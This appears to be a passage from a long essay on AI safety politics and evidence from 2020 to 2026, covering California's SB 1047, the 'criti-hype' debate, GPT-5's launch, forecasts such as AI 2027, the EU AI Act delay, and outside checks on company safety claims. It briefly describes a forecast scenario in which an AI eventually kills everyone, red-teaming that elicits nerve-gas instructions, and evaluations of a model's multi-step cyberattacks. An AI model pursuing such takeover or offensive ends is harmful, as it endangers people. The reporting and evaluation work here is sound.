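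OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, California's AI safety bill. OpenAI argued that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state, and that Congress should make such rules. After amendments that weakened the state's power to act before a disaster, Anthropic judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported the bill, as did more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies.

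Many opponents called the danger speculative. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat in Congress, objected that the bill focused on hypothetical risks to humanity and neglected demonstrable ones such as misinformation and deepfakes. Supporters replied that a law meant to prevent a catastrophe has to be passed before one happens.

Governor Gavin Newsom had publicly drawn a similar line between demonstrable and hypothetical risks. But in his message vetoing the bill on September 29, 2024, he agreed that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he did not dismiss the warnings as hype. He objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He added that any state rules must be based on "empirical evidence and science".

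Newsom's first objection implies that a law can falsely reassure people about safety, just as a company can. His second, the call for evidence, is harder for anyone warning of a catastrophe to answer, because nobody has data on an event that has never happened. Developers can, however, test whether a model has the abilities that would make such an event possible. SB 1047 would have required them to plan these tests, so the veto also delayed one way of getting the evidence he asked for.

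### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word criti-hype in a 2021 essay for criticism that accepts a technology's exaggerated promises and turns them into fears. His targets were mainly academics and journalists, who he thought had taken companies' sales material at face value. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, connects the word with an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. When critics claim that Meta can control people's minds with advertising, they repeat what Meta would like its investors to believe.

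According to the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel later complained that scholars who denounce technological harm prefer to study fashionable inventions that few people use yet over ones already hurting people.

Criti-hype is criticism that overestimates the technology, and a critic can be guilty of it while being sincere and earning nothing from it. The charge fails if the technology is as powerful as the critic says. It was reasonable for GPT-2 but is much less convincing for Mythos, because people outside the company could check that model's ability to break into software.

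The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued in Scientific American in 2023 that talk of the end of humanity draws attention away from harms such as wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography, and suits the companies responsible. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, makes the milder claim that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, "intentional or not", because a technology that could wipe out civilisation "can surely handle some work emails". Serazio was answering Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and insisted that his colleagues' fears were not a marketing stunt.

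Serazio is right that the two are compatible. A locksmith who warns of burglaries may believe the warning, profit from it and be correct. The profit is a reason to give the locksmith's word less weight and to ask someone who has no financial interest in the answer.

### What researchers outside the companies think

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander disputes three versions of the charge that fear is marketing: that companies warn of extinction to make their products sound powerful, to distract people from present harms, or to win rules that shut out competitors. He calls all three "clearly false". His main reasons are that experts outside the companies are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders said the same things before they had companies.

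For the first, he relies on a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented work at major AI conferences. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority.

Earlier surveys by the same group found similar but slightly lower concern. In 2023, depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of 2,778 researchers gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly bad outcome. The median answer was 5% for some wordings and 10% for another. Only about 15% of those invited took part, and worried researchers may have been more willing to answer.

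Expertise in building AI is different from expertise in forecasting. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists gave a median 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, while people with excellent records on shorter-term predictions gave about 0.4%.

These surveys show that concern extends well beyond the companies. Alexander does not compare the two groups' answers, so the surveys don't show that outsiders are as worried as insiders. The 1,580 researchers' opinions are also not fully independent, because AI researchers read the same papers and talk to one another. In the Bayesian example, one careful speaker's warning raised a listener's belief in the danger from 5% to about 30%. A second careful speaker who had studied the matter separately would raise it to 77%, but one who was only repeating the first would leave it at 30%. The researchers' agreement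 is stronger evidence than mere repetition but weaker than the same number of independent judgments.

Individuals who gave something up are more persuasive. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and risked losing about $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise it. Hinton resigned from Google to speak freely, though Alexander's description of him as unaffiliated is a stretch, since he had worked there for a decade. People can also gain from saying the risk is low. Yann LeCun, who shared the prize with Hinton and Bengio, says he isn't worried, and he runs a $3 billion AI company.

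Alexander's second reason is well documented. Dario Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. These early statements make it very unlikely that the two men invented the fear to sell chatbots, but they do not explain why the men repeat their warnings now or how they time them. People who expected AI to become enormously powerful were also the most likely to start companies to build it, so the same people could believe in the danger and have a financial interest in the technology without any plot.

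### Do warnings sell AI?

The charge that AI warnings are a sales tactic needs evidence that frightening people about AI attracts customers or investors. Marcus notes that Anthropic's valuation jumped after the Mythos announcement. But investors had also just learned that the company had a much better model, which would have impressed them even if the company had issued no warning.

Serazio's own research is evidence against the charge that fear is marketing, at least for ordinary customers. He found themes of empowerment and efficiency in more than seventy recent AI commercials. They showed AI organising book clubs and helping children write fan letters. If warnings of extinction attracted customers, some company would probably have used them in a television commercial. Investors and governments may respond differently, since they care more about how powerful the technology will become.

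The sales motive is therefore plausible for some audiences, but nobody cited here has measured its effect. The motive also gives no reason to discount Bengio or the researchers who resigned.

### Do warnings distract from present harms?

Bender and Hanna's version of the charge is easier to test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran in 2024 with 10,800 people. Participants in three of the groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to human existence, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York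 Times so that the groups' reading would differ in content but not in tone.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how serious they would be. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second had 3,000 split equally between Britain and the United States, and the third had 4,800 Americans. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed average ratings.

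| Rating | Scale | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI can cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Immediate harms are likely | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harms would be serious | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. Extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction but did not reliably make them less worried about anything else. The only result that supports the distraction theory, the fall of 0.42, narrowly missed significance after correction and did not recur in the larger third experiment. People thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophe, whatever they had read.

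This is good evidence against the idea that fear of one danger pushes out fear of another in a reader's mind. But the experiments did not measure competition for front-page space or legislators' time, which are limited, whereas a person can raise every rating on a questionnaire at once. Critics worry about that competition too. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to such critics, quotes a Nature editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to an essay in The Wire Science, it is also much easier for developers to discuss a hypothetical threat than the harm they already cause.

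In California, to take one small example, the long argument over catastrophe did not stop the legislature from dealing with present harms, though legislators might have done more without it. In the month when Newsom was deciding on SB 1047, he signed more than a dozen other AI bills, several of them about deepfakes.

Warnings about extinction were a poor way to distract the public, if that was what companies intended. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have not produced lasting public action, because people avoid thinking about death and find nothing personally relevant in the story. Concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health.

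### Do warnings help big companies write the rules?

Alexander considers regulatory capture the most popular version of the charge. If only a few large companies can handle a dangerous technology, the government may license them and keep everyone else out. Altman gave this theory some support in May 2023, when he asked the Senate for an agency to license the most powerful models.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a bill that would have held the largest AI companies responsible for disasters. The bill exempted small developers, so it would have been a poor way to shut them out. A company that had warned of extinction mainly to get regulation would have been more likely to support the bill, or at least to ask for changes, as Anthropic did.

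There is also some evidence of what OpenAI's leaders thought in private. In 2017 Page Hedley, an adviser whom Amodei had hired, proposed that the leading laboratories form a coalition to prevent a reckless race. Hedley told The New Yorker, in an article Alexander quotes, that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, could not see how this would help the company beat its competitors. If Hedley remembers correctly, at least one of OpenAI's founders did not yet see safety as a route to market power.

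A weaker version of the theory fits the record better. On the day of the extinction statement, the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz suggested that AI executives might be following social media companies, which had asked for regulation in order to get a say in how the laws were written. AI executives did get a say, and the first results were voluntary pledges. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* observes that Amodei warns of catastrophe for civilisation but proposes to start with laws on transparency. Amodei answers that lawmakers need the information before they can write stricter rules. He may be sincere, but such laws would also require little of Anthropic, which already publishes long reports on its models.

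## 2025: a disappointing launch, talk of a bubble and the case against regulation

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, after its chief executive, Sam Altman, had spent months raising expectations, and many users were disappointed. Two days after the release, the White House's adviser on AI said that the people predicting catastrophe had been wrong, using the latest products as evidence. Enough has happened since then to check his argument.

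### What people expected of GPT-5

According to Understanding AI, GPT-4 was so advanced in 2023 that competitors took a year to match it, so people expected another leap from its long-delayed successor, GPT-5. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* traces the delays to December 2024, when The Wall Street Journal reported that the project was straining OpenAI's computing capacity. In February 2025 OpenAI released a much larger model that many people had assumed would be GPT-5. Understanding AI argues that OpenAI called it GPT-4.5 because its performance was disappointing.

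At the GPT-5 launch, Altman likened GPT-3 to "a high school student" (Smith, 2025, *ChatGPT-5 underwhelming you?*) and presented the new model as a PhD-level expert. But OpenAI had removed its older models without warning, which upset users who liked GPT-4o's warmer manner. The software that routed questions to a fast or slow version of GPT-5 also malfunctioned, so some people judged the model by its weakest version.

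Within the hour, the odds on one betting site of OpenAI having the best model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14%, according to Marcus's *GPT-5 overdue, overhyped and underwhelming*. Altman soon admitted that the company had "totally screwed up" the launch and brought GPT-4o back, according to Roytburg's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (2025). The Financial Times asked whether AI was "hitting a wall". Newport's *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, a summary of his New Yorker article, told readers they could safely ignore the industry's grander claims, at least for now.

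### How big was the step?

Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* blames the disappointment on an unfair comparison. People compared GPT-5 with models released a few months earlier, but they remembered GPT-4 as an improvement on much older technology. Some tests had also become too easy to show another large gain. On one coding test, GPT-3 scored zero, GPT-4 67% and GPT-5 93%, so even a perfect model could not have repeated GPT-4's gain.

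METR, an independent evaluator, uses a measure with no maximum score. It times how long people take to complete programming tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The first three columns below come from Obsolete's article, and the last is calculated from them.

| Model | Months since the model above | Task length at 50% success | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
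| GPT-3 | – | 9 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | 34 | 5 minutes | 6.7 months |
| GPT-5 | 29 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 6.1 months |

GPT-4 multiplied the task length by 33 and GPT-5 by 27, but GPT-5 took five months less, so progress sped up slightly. The measure covers only programming, and Obsolete mentions another METR experiment in which AI tools slowed programmers down but made them feel faster.

The critics had a point about method. GPT-4.5 suggested that making models bigger was bringing smaller gains than before. Much of the recent progress had come from training models to reason at length before answering, and OpenAI's earlier products already included those gains. Anyone who had expected size alone to produce human-level AI had good reason to reconsider.

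### The claim that 95% of company projects failed

Later that month, a statistic seemed to confirm the disappointment. In *MIT report*, a Fortune article, Estrada (2025) wrote that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. The figure came from MIT NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose *The GenAI Divide* (2025) put spending at $30–40 billion and claimed that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return".

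The researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 business leaders at conferences. They counted a specialised AI tool as successful if users or executives reported a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. About 60% of organisations had looked into such tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into successful use.

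By those figures, a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded. Most of the other 95% had never run one, so the figures do not support the headline about failing pilots. The evidence of success and failure also came from interviews, not audited accounts, and a company may have a return it has not measured. NANDA develops technology for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, so its recommendation that companies buy tools that learn and remember suited its own work.

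The figure also left out ordinary chatbots. The same researchers found that employees at more than 90% of companies used personal chatbot accounts for work, while only 40% of companies had official subscriptions, as Fortune (2025) reported. Any time those employees saved would not have appeared in a company project's results.

Even an accurate figure for returns would be a poor measure of danger. A program that writes software may not make a bank any money but could still help a thief break into the bank's computer systems.

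### Fears of a bubble

Gartner, the consultancy behind the hype cycle, judged in June that generative AI was heading towards the "trough of disillusionment", according to eDiscovery Today's *GenAI Is Heading Toward the Trough* (2025). It cited the difficulty of proving the technology's value to businesses. Gartner could not have been reacting to the launch of GPT-5, which came out two months later. In August Gartner (2025) put AI agents at the peak of inflated expectations, so it was not declaring the whole field a disappointment.

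In mid-August Altman told reporters that investors were overexcited about AI. Technology shares fell a few days later. Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) explains that traders misread both Altman's remark and the MIT report: Altman had not been talking about publicly traded companies, and the MIT researchers had not condemned AI as a whole. By October the Bank of England was warning that AI companies' share prices could fall sharply.

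People who call something a bubble are saying that investors have paid too much for it. Investors in internet companies lost fortunes in 2000, but the internet went on to change daily life. A crash in AI shares could slow research by cutting funding, which would give people more time to prepare for dangerous systems, but it would not show that such systems were impossible.

### David Sacks's argument

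David Sacks is a technology investor whom Donald Trump chose in December 2024 to advise on AI and cryptocurrency. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints his August 9 post, which begins, "The Doomer narratives were wrong." In those narratives, according to Sacks, the leading AI model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a superintelligence. He wrote that the leading models instead performed about equally well, companies kept overtaking one another, and each model was developing its own strengths.

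From this, Sacks concluded that competition among five big American companies would prevent any one of them from gaining total control. He also called predictions of mass unemployment "as overhyped as AGI itself", because models still needed people to set their goals and check their work. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task.) He added that the situation could change.

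Sacks's argument was compatible with GPT-5 being a good model. The economist Tyler Cowen was "quite pleased" with the model and still agreed that it counted against extreme scenarios. A good but unsurprising model from one of several evenly matched companies fits Sacks's view better than one company pulling far ahead would.

But few of the forecasters Sacks was answering had predicted that anyone would pull far ahead by August 2025. They expected a feedback loop to begin once AI could do most of the work of AI research, which the best-known scenario placed in 2027. Close competition before then was likely whether or not they were right, so seeing it should hardly have changed anyone's mind.

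Several equally capable models are not necessarily safer than one. Competition limits the power of any single company, but it also gives each company a reason to skip tests that might delay a release. The number of competitors also does not affect whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

In Washington, the disappointment spread well beyond Sacks. In *GPT-5*, Mowshowitz quotes the AI policy specialist Dave Kasten, who said that "tons of people who barely use AI" were asking him what would happen now that GPT-5 had failed. Kasten did not think it had. His remark is an anecdote, but it describes people with little experience of AI judging it by the reputation of one product.

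### Two forecasts from April 2025

Two detailed forecasts, published within two weeks of each other, had already set out what believers and sceptics expected. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of an invented company, OpenBrain, whose AI learns to write software better than any person and takes over the company's research in 2027. Each generation speeds up work on the next, and superintelligence arrives by the end of that year. In one ending the United States slows down and keeps control, and in the other it races China and the AI eventually kills everyone.

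In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expected AI to bring change over decades. They compared it to electricity and the internet, "normal" technologies that still transformed the world. A new laboratory method has to become a useful product, and people then have to adopt it and reorganise their work around it. Factory owners took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they first had to redesign their factories. Hospitals and banks would be slower still with AI, since mistakes there can do serious harm and regulators insist on caution.

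The two teams disagreed most about whether those limits applied to research. If AI can do research inside one company's computers, it does not have to wait for hospitals to change. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that ability is not the same as power, and that people could restrict what an AI system was allowed to do. They wanted governments to make society more resilient to accidents and misuse, and opposed trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands because they thought this would make society more fragile.

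In a joint essay in the magazine Asterisk in November 2025, both teams agreed that AI was a normal technology so far, that a very strong form of AGI would not be, and that governments should watch for any secret intelligence explosion. That month the *AI 2027* team also added a note to its scenario, explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI when they published, but that their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving, were somewhat later.

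The scenario's predictions were specific enough to check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as they had predicted, and they later raised that figure to about 75%. By the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers had slipped to late 2029. In April, after strong results from new models, he brought it forward to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*).

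METR prompted the largest revision in November 2026, when it estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this acceleration came five months earlier than in their original scenario. They now expect AI that can replace human researchers sometime in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. METR's estimate covers only one company, it would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times, and the revised date is still only a forecast. But forecasters who moved their dates later when progress was slow and earlier when it was fast deserve more credit than those who only moved them in one direction.

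### Did disappointment make regulators retreat?

Most of the American retreat from regulation came before GPT-5's launch in August 2025, so the launch could not have caused it.

| 2025 | Towards lighter rules | Towards stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
| January | Trump revokes President Biden's main order on AI safety | |
| February | At the Paris AI summit, Vice President JD Vance attacks "excessive" regulation | The EU's first bans on certain uses of AI take effect |
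| June | | New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act |
| July | Trump publishes his AI Action Plan | The Senate votes 99–1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws |
| August | | EU rules for general-purpose models take effect, five days before GPT-5's release |
| September | | California enacts SB 53 |
| November | The European Commission proposes to delay parts of its AI Act | |
| December | Trump orders federal agencies to challenge state AI laws | New York's governor signs a softened RAISE Act |

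SB 53 was a narrower successor to the bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for avoiding catastrophe and to report serious incidents to the state. Newsom signed it seven weeks after GPT-5's release, when talk of AI progress hitting a wall was at its height. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. Neither law is strict, but legislators would have had no reason to pass them if they had thought the danger was over.

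The change of government explains the American turn against regulation much better than GPT-5's disappointing launch does. Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's order, and he appointed Sacks eight months before GPT-5. Competition with China added to the pressure after China's DeepSeek released an impressive model in January 2025. Goldman (2025), in *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan*, describes a July event at which technology investors celebrated a policy they had helped to shape. Mowshowitz, who thinks the policy is dangerous, points out that GPT-5 could not have caused decisions officials had already made, and calls it merely their "latest talking point".

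Obsolete suggests one effect on policy, noting that shortly after Sacks's post, Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China. But Nvidia had already announced in mid-July that the government would allow the sales. A think-tank researcher told the Financial Times that the administration's enthusiasm for exporting American AI probably reflected less belief in a sudden takeoff. That skepticism may well have mattered, but Sacks and his colleagues seem to have held it before the launch.

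Sacks kept arguing for light regulation after the talk of GPT-5 had faded. In November 2025 he blamed public dislike of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026) reports that by January he was arguing that pessimism could make America lose the AI race. That argument assumes AI is important enough to make the race worth winning, so it rests more on high hopes for the technology than on disappointment with it.

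### The European delay

At first sight, the European Union's AI Act fits the theory best. On July 4, 2025, a Commission spokesman said there was "no stop the clock, there is no grace period, there is no pause", according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. On November 19, three months after GPT-5's launch, the Commission proposed a delay.

But the Commission was already open to a pause in June, before the launch, if the tools companies needed to comply were not ready, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025). In early July, the heads of 46 companies asked for a two-year pause. They complained that complex rules were endangering "Europe's AI ambitions", according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules*. The broader campaign to simplify European rules dates from October 2024, when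 national leaders called for action on two reports about Europe's economic weakness.

There was also a practical problem, because the technical standards meant to tell companies how to comply with the Act were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the bodies writing them missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard appeared only in October 2026. Companies would have had to follow detailed rules without knowing what counted as compliance.

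The European Parliament approved the delay on June 16, 2026, by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*). National governments approved it on June 29, and it came into force on July 27, six days before many of the rules were originally due to apply. Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as programs that sort job applications, now apply from December 2, 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Rules for AI built into products such as medical devices apply from August 2, 2028, a year later than planned.

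The delay did not affect the main rules for companies that make general-purpose models like GPT-5. Those rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. If officials had concluded from GPT-5 that fears of powerful AI were exaggerated, these are the rules they would most likely have postponed. The law that introduced the delay also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who considers the Act too demanding, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that most of the changes are cosmetic and that Brussels has mainly given itself more time.

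Lobbying, missing standards and worry about competitiveness are enough to explain the delay, though a gloomier mood about AI may have made it easier to pass.

### What happened after the disappointment

Talk that AI progress had stalled soon faded. In January 2026 the software developer Simon Willison wrote that two models released late in 2025, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, had crossed "an invisible capability line" and could take on much harder programming problems. By April, Anthropic had built Mythos, and the company's coding tool was bringing in revenue at an annual rate of more than $2.5 billion.

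Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into a Capabilities Index, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In its newsletter of November 11, 2026, Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174. The best score therefore rose about 20 points in the fourteen months before GPT-5 and 24 in the fifteen months after it, with no sign of the supposed wall.

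As Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted, progress in the laboratory did not spread everywhere at once. Gartner (2026) reported in October that only 17% of organisations had deployed AI agents, and expected companies to cancel more than 40% of such projects by the end of 2027. It also found that businesses now worried less about what models could do than about whether products were reliable and worth the cost. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) separates where AI is heading from how fast and how far it will go. Sceptics can accept that AI will take over much of AI research and still doubt that the world will change within a year or two.

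GPT-5's disappointing launch in August 2025 should have made a reasonable listener somewhat less worried about AI, but it was far from showing that the warnings were wrong. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the listener saw a 25% chance that very powerful AI was near and a 20% chance that such AI would be dangerous. A disappointing flagship product is somewhat more likely if powerful AI is far off, say 60% likely in that case and 40% likely if it is near. The launch should then have lowered the listener's estimate that powerful AI was near from 25% to about 18%. After the launch, a careful speaker's warning would have raised the listener's estimate of the danger to 23%, compared with 30% before it.

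The launch was weak evidence partly because OpenAI had not tried to build the most powerful model it could. Altman said the company was short of computer chips and could have made "another giant model", but chose one cheap enough to serve to everyone. A product's reception may also not reflect the abilities that matter for safety. While users were complaining about GPT-5's personality, OpenAI was concerned enough about its knowledge of biology to treat the reasoning version as a possible aid to making weapons and add safeguards. Obsolete argues that if each new model that anyone can download adds only a little to the risk, each will seem unremarkable, including the one that finally makes an attack possible.

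Sacks thought close competition between the leading models had ruled out a feedback loop in which AI helps produce better AI. The models are still close together. In November 2026, Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index. Yet by METR's estimate, AI was already speeding up AI research, the first stage of that loop.

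## 2020 to 2026: outside checks on what AI companies say about safety

METR, an organization outside Anthropic, estimated that AI was speeding up the company's research, but much of its evidence came from Anthropic's own files. In an outside check like this, an organization the developer does not control examines the developer's claim. People who distrust the developer then need to trust only the checker. Whether they should depends largely on how much the checker saw and was free to publish.

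### Claims that outsiders can test

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) used a comparison with air travel to explain why AI companies needed more than published principles. Airline passengers trust the laws, technology and institutions that keep flying safe, rather than aircraft makers' publicity about safety. Many AI companies had adopted ethical principles by 2020, but outsiders could not tell whether the companies followed them.

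Brundage and colleagues, almost sixty researchers from companies, universities and policy institutes, wanted developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning statements that could turn out to be false and that people could assess using evidence and arguments. "Three outside experts attacked the model for a week and twice got it to explain how to make nerve gas" would qualify, though it sounds much less reassuring than "Our model is safe", which is too vague.

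"Toward Trustworthy AI Development," a 2020 paper, recommended ten ways to support developers' claims about AI safety. Some involve institutions, such as audits by third parties, "red teams" that attack a system to find its weaknesses, and rewards for people who report flaws. Others involve software, such as logs that let an investigator reconstruct what a system did. The rest involve hardware and computing power, including a recommendation that at least one laboratory measure in detail how much computing power a single project used. If that had become normal practice, outsiders might have been able to check OpenAI's 2023 promise to give its Superalignment team 20% of its computing power.

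Brundage and colleagues also warned that nobody can verify some important claims, and that governments would still have to give developers reasons to behave well. Several of the co-authors worked for OpenAI at the time, including Elizabeth Barnes, who later founded METR.

### Scores for sixteen companies

Seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023, and nine more had joined them by July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues tried to find out which companies had kept their commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models and whether it reported the models' limitations. They searched for answers in documents the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. A company scored a point only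 if its documents showed that it had done what the question asked.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, the last to join, scored lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report anything publicly, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. Some companies that scored zero on protecting model weights also hardly develop models. A company can also score well despite breaking a serious promise. OpenAI scored highest for a period in which it disbanded its Superalignment team.

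Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which were often vague and came with no way to monitor them. They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them, and suggest that companies could report after six months on what they had done.

### False claims in advertising

Officials can punish a company for a false safety claim if the claim is specific enough to test. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, acted against Evolv in November 2024 and Workado in April 2025. Texas's attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies in September 2024.

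| Company and product | Claim | What officials alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Evolv, weapons scanners used in schools | The scanners find weapons and ignore harmless belongings | They missed weapons, including a seven-inch knife later used in a stabbing at a school |
| Workado, a detector of AI-written text | 98% accurate | 53% accurate on general text |
| Pieces Technologies, summaries of hospital patients' records | Fewer than one severe error per 100,000 | The figure was probably wrong |

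None of the three companies paid a fine, and Pieces denied wrongdoing. Evolv had to let some schools cancel their contracts, and Workado had to stop making accuracy claims it could not support. These penalties were light, and the claims were easier to judge than most statements about AI safety. For example, anyone with a few hundred essays could have found that Workado's detector did little better than chance.

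The Pieces claim would have been much harder to check. Even if an auditor found no severe errors, they would have to read about 300,000 summaries to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000. The settlement required Pieces either to explain how it calculated any such figure it advertised or to have an independent auditor assess its products.

Evolv's case shows that an independent test is not enough if the full results are not published. A sports-security centre at the University of Southern Mississippi tested Evolv's scanner, and the company publicised a version of the results with high scores. In 2022 the BBC reported that the full report, which Evolv had not published, showed that the scanner missed large knives in 42% of 24 attempts.

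### Was the Mythos warning promotion?

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. This made its warning about the model hard to check. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a sceptic who thought the announcement "smells overhyped", partly because outsiders could not evaluate the model. The complaint was fair, because without access the public cannot tell whether a company is withholding a dangerous model or exaggerating an ordinary one.

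The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did get to test Mythos. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as "a step up over previous frontier models", with the clearest improvement in simulated attacks that required many steps. Mythos completed the whole attack on one simulated network in three of ten attempts, and no other model had ever completed it. But the technology journalist Tom Quinn reported that AISI could not determine whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems, because the networks it had broken into were vulnerable.

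Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviews all the public evidence Epoch AI could find. It separates two abilities that Anthropic had mentioned together, both of which an attacker needs: finding a flaw in software, and working out how to exploit a flaw that someone has already found.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measured exploitation, into a single score. On this score, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on several tests and had been released without leading to a catastrophe. Epoch AI found that some of these test comparisons had used an early, weaker version of Mythos, and others had used tests so easy that both models scored close to the maximum.

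The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Across 21 major organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Mythos may have been far better at finding them, but these organisations were also searching much harder than before because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use. Older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. A startup called AISLE said that even small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it.

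The developers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already checked their code with other AI tools. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead developer saw "no evidence" that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Curl is an unusually hard test because other tools had already removed the easier bugs. But it is one of the few cases where outsiders could compare Mythos with earlier tools.

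Epoch concluded that Mythos's abilities "aren't just 'hype'", but was unsure how much better it was at finding flaws. Its review was not completely independent, because some of the scores it used came from Anthropic and other developers. Rob Wiblin was less certain in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, where he put the odds that people had overstated the model's abilities at 50/50. Critics had called his own video about Mythos too alarmist.

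Anthropic therefore had reason to warn that Mythos could turn known flaws into working attacks, but the sceptics also had reason to doubt that the model was equally far ahead at finding new ones. Because of the prevention paradox, neither review could show how much damage Mythos would have done if Anthropic had released it in April.

### The assurance in Anthropic's August report

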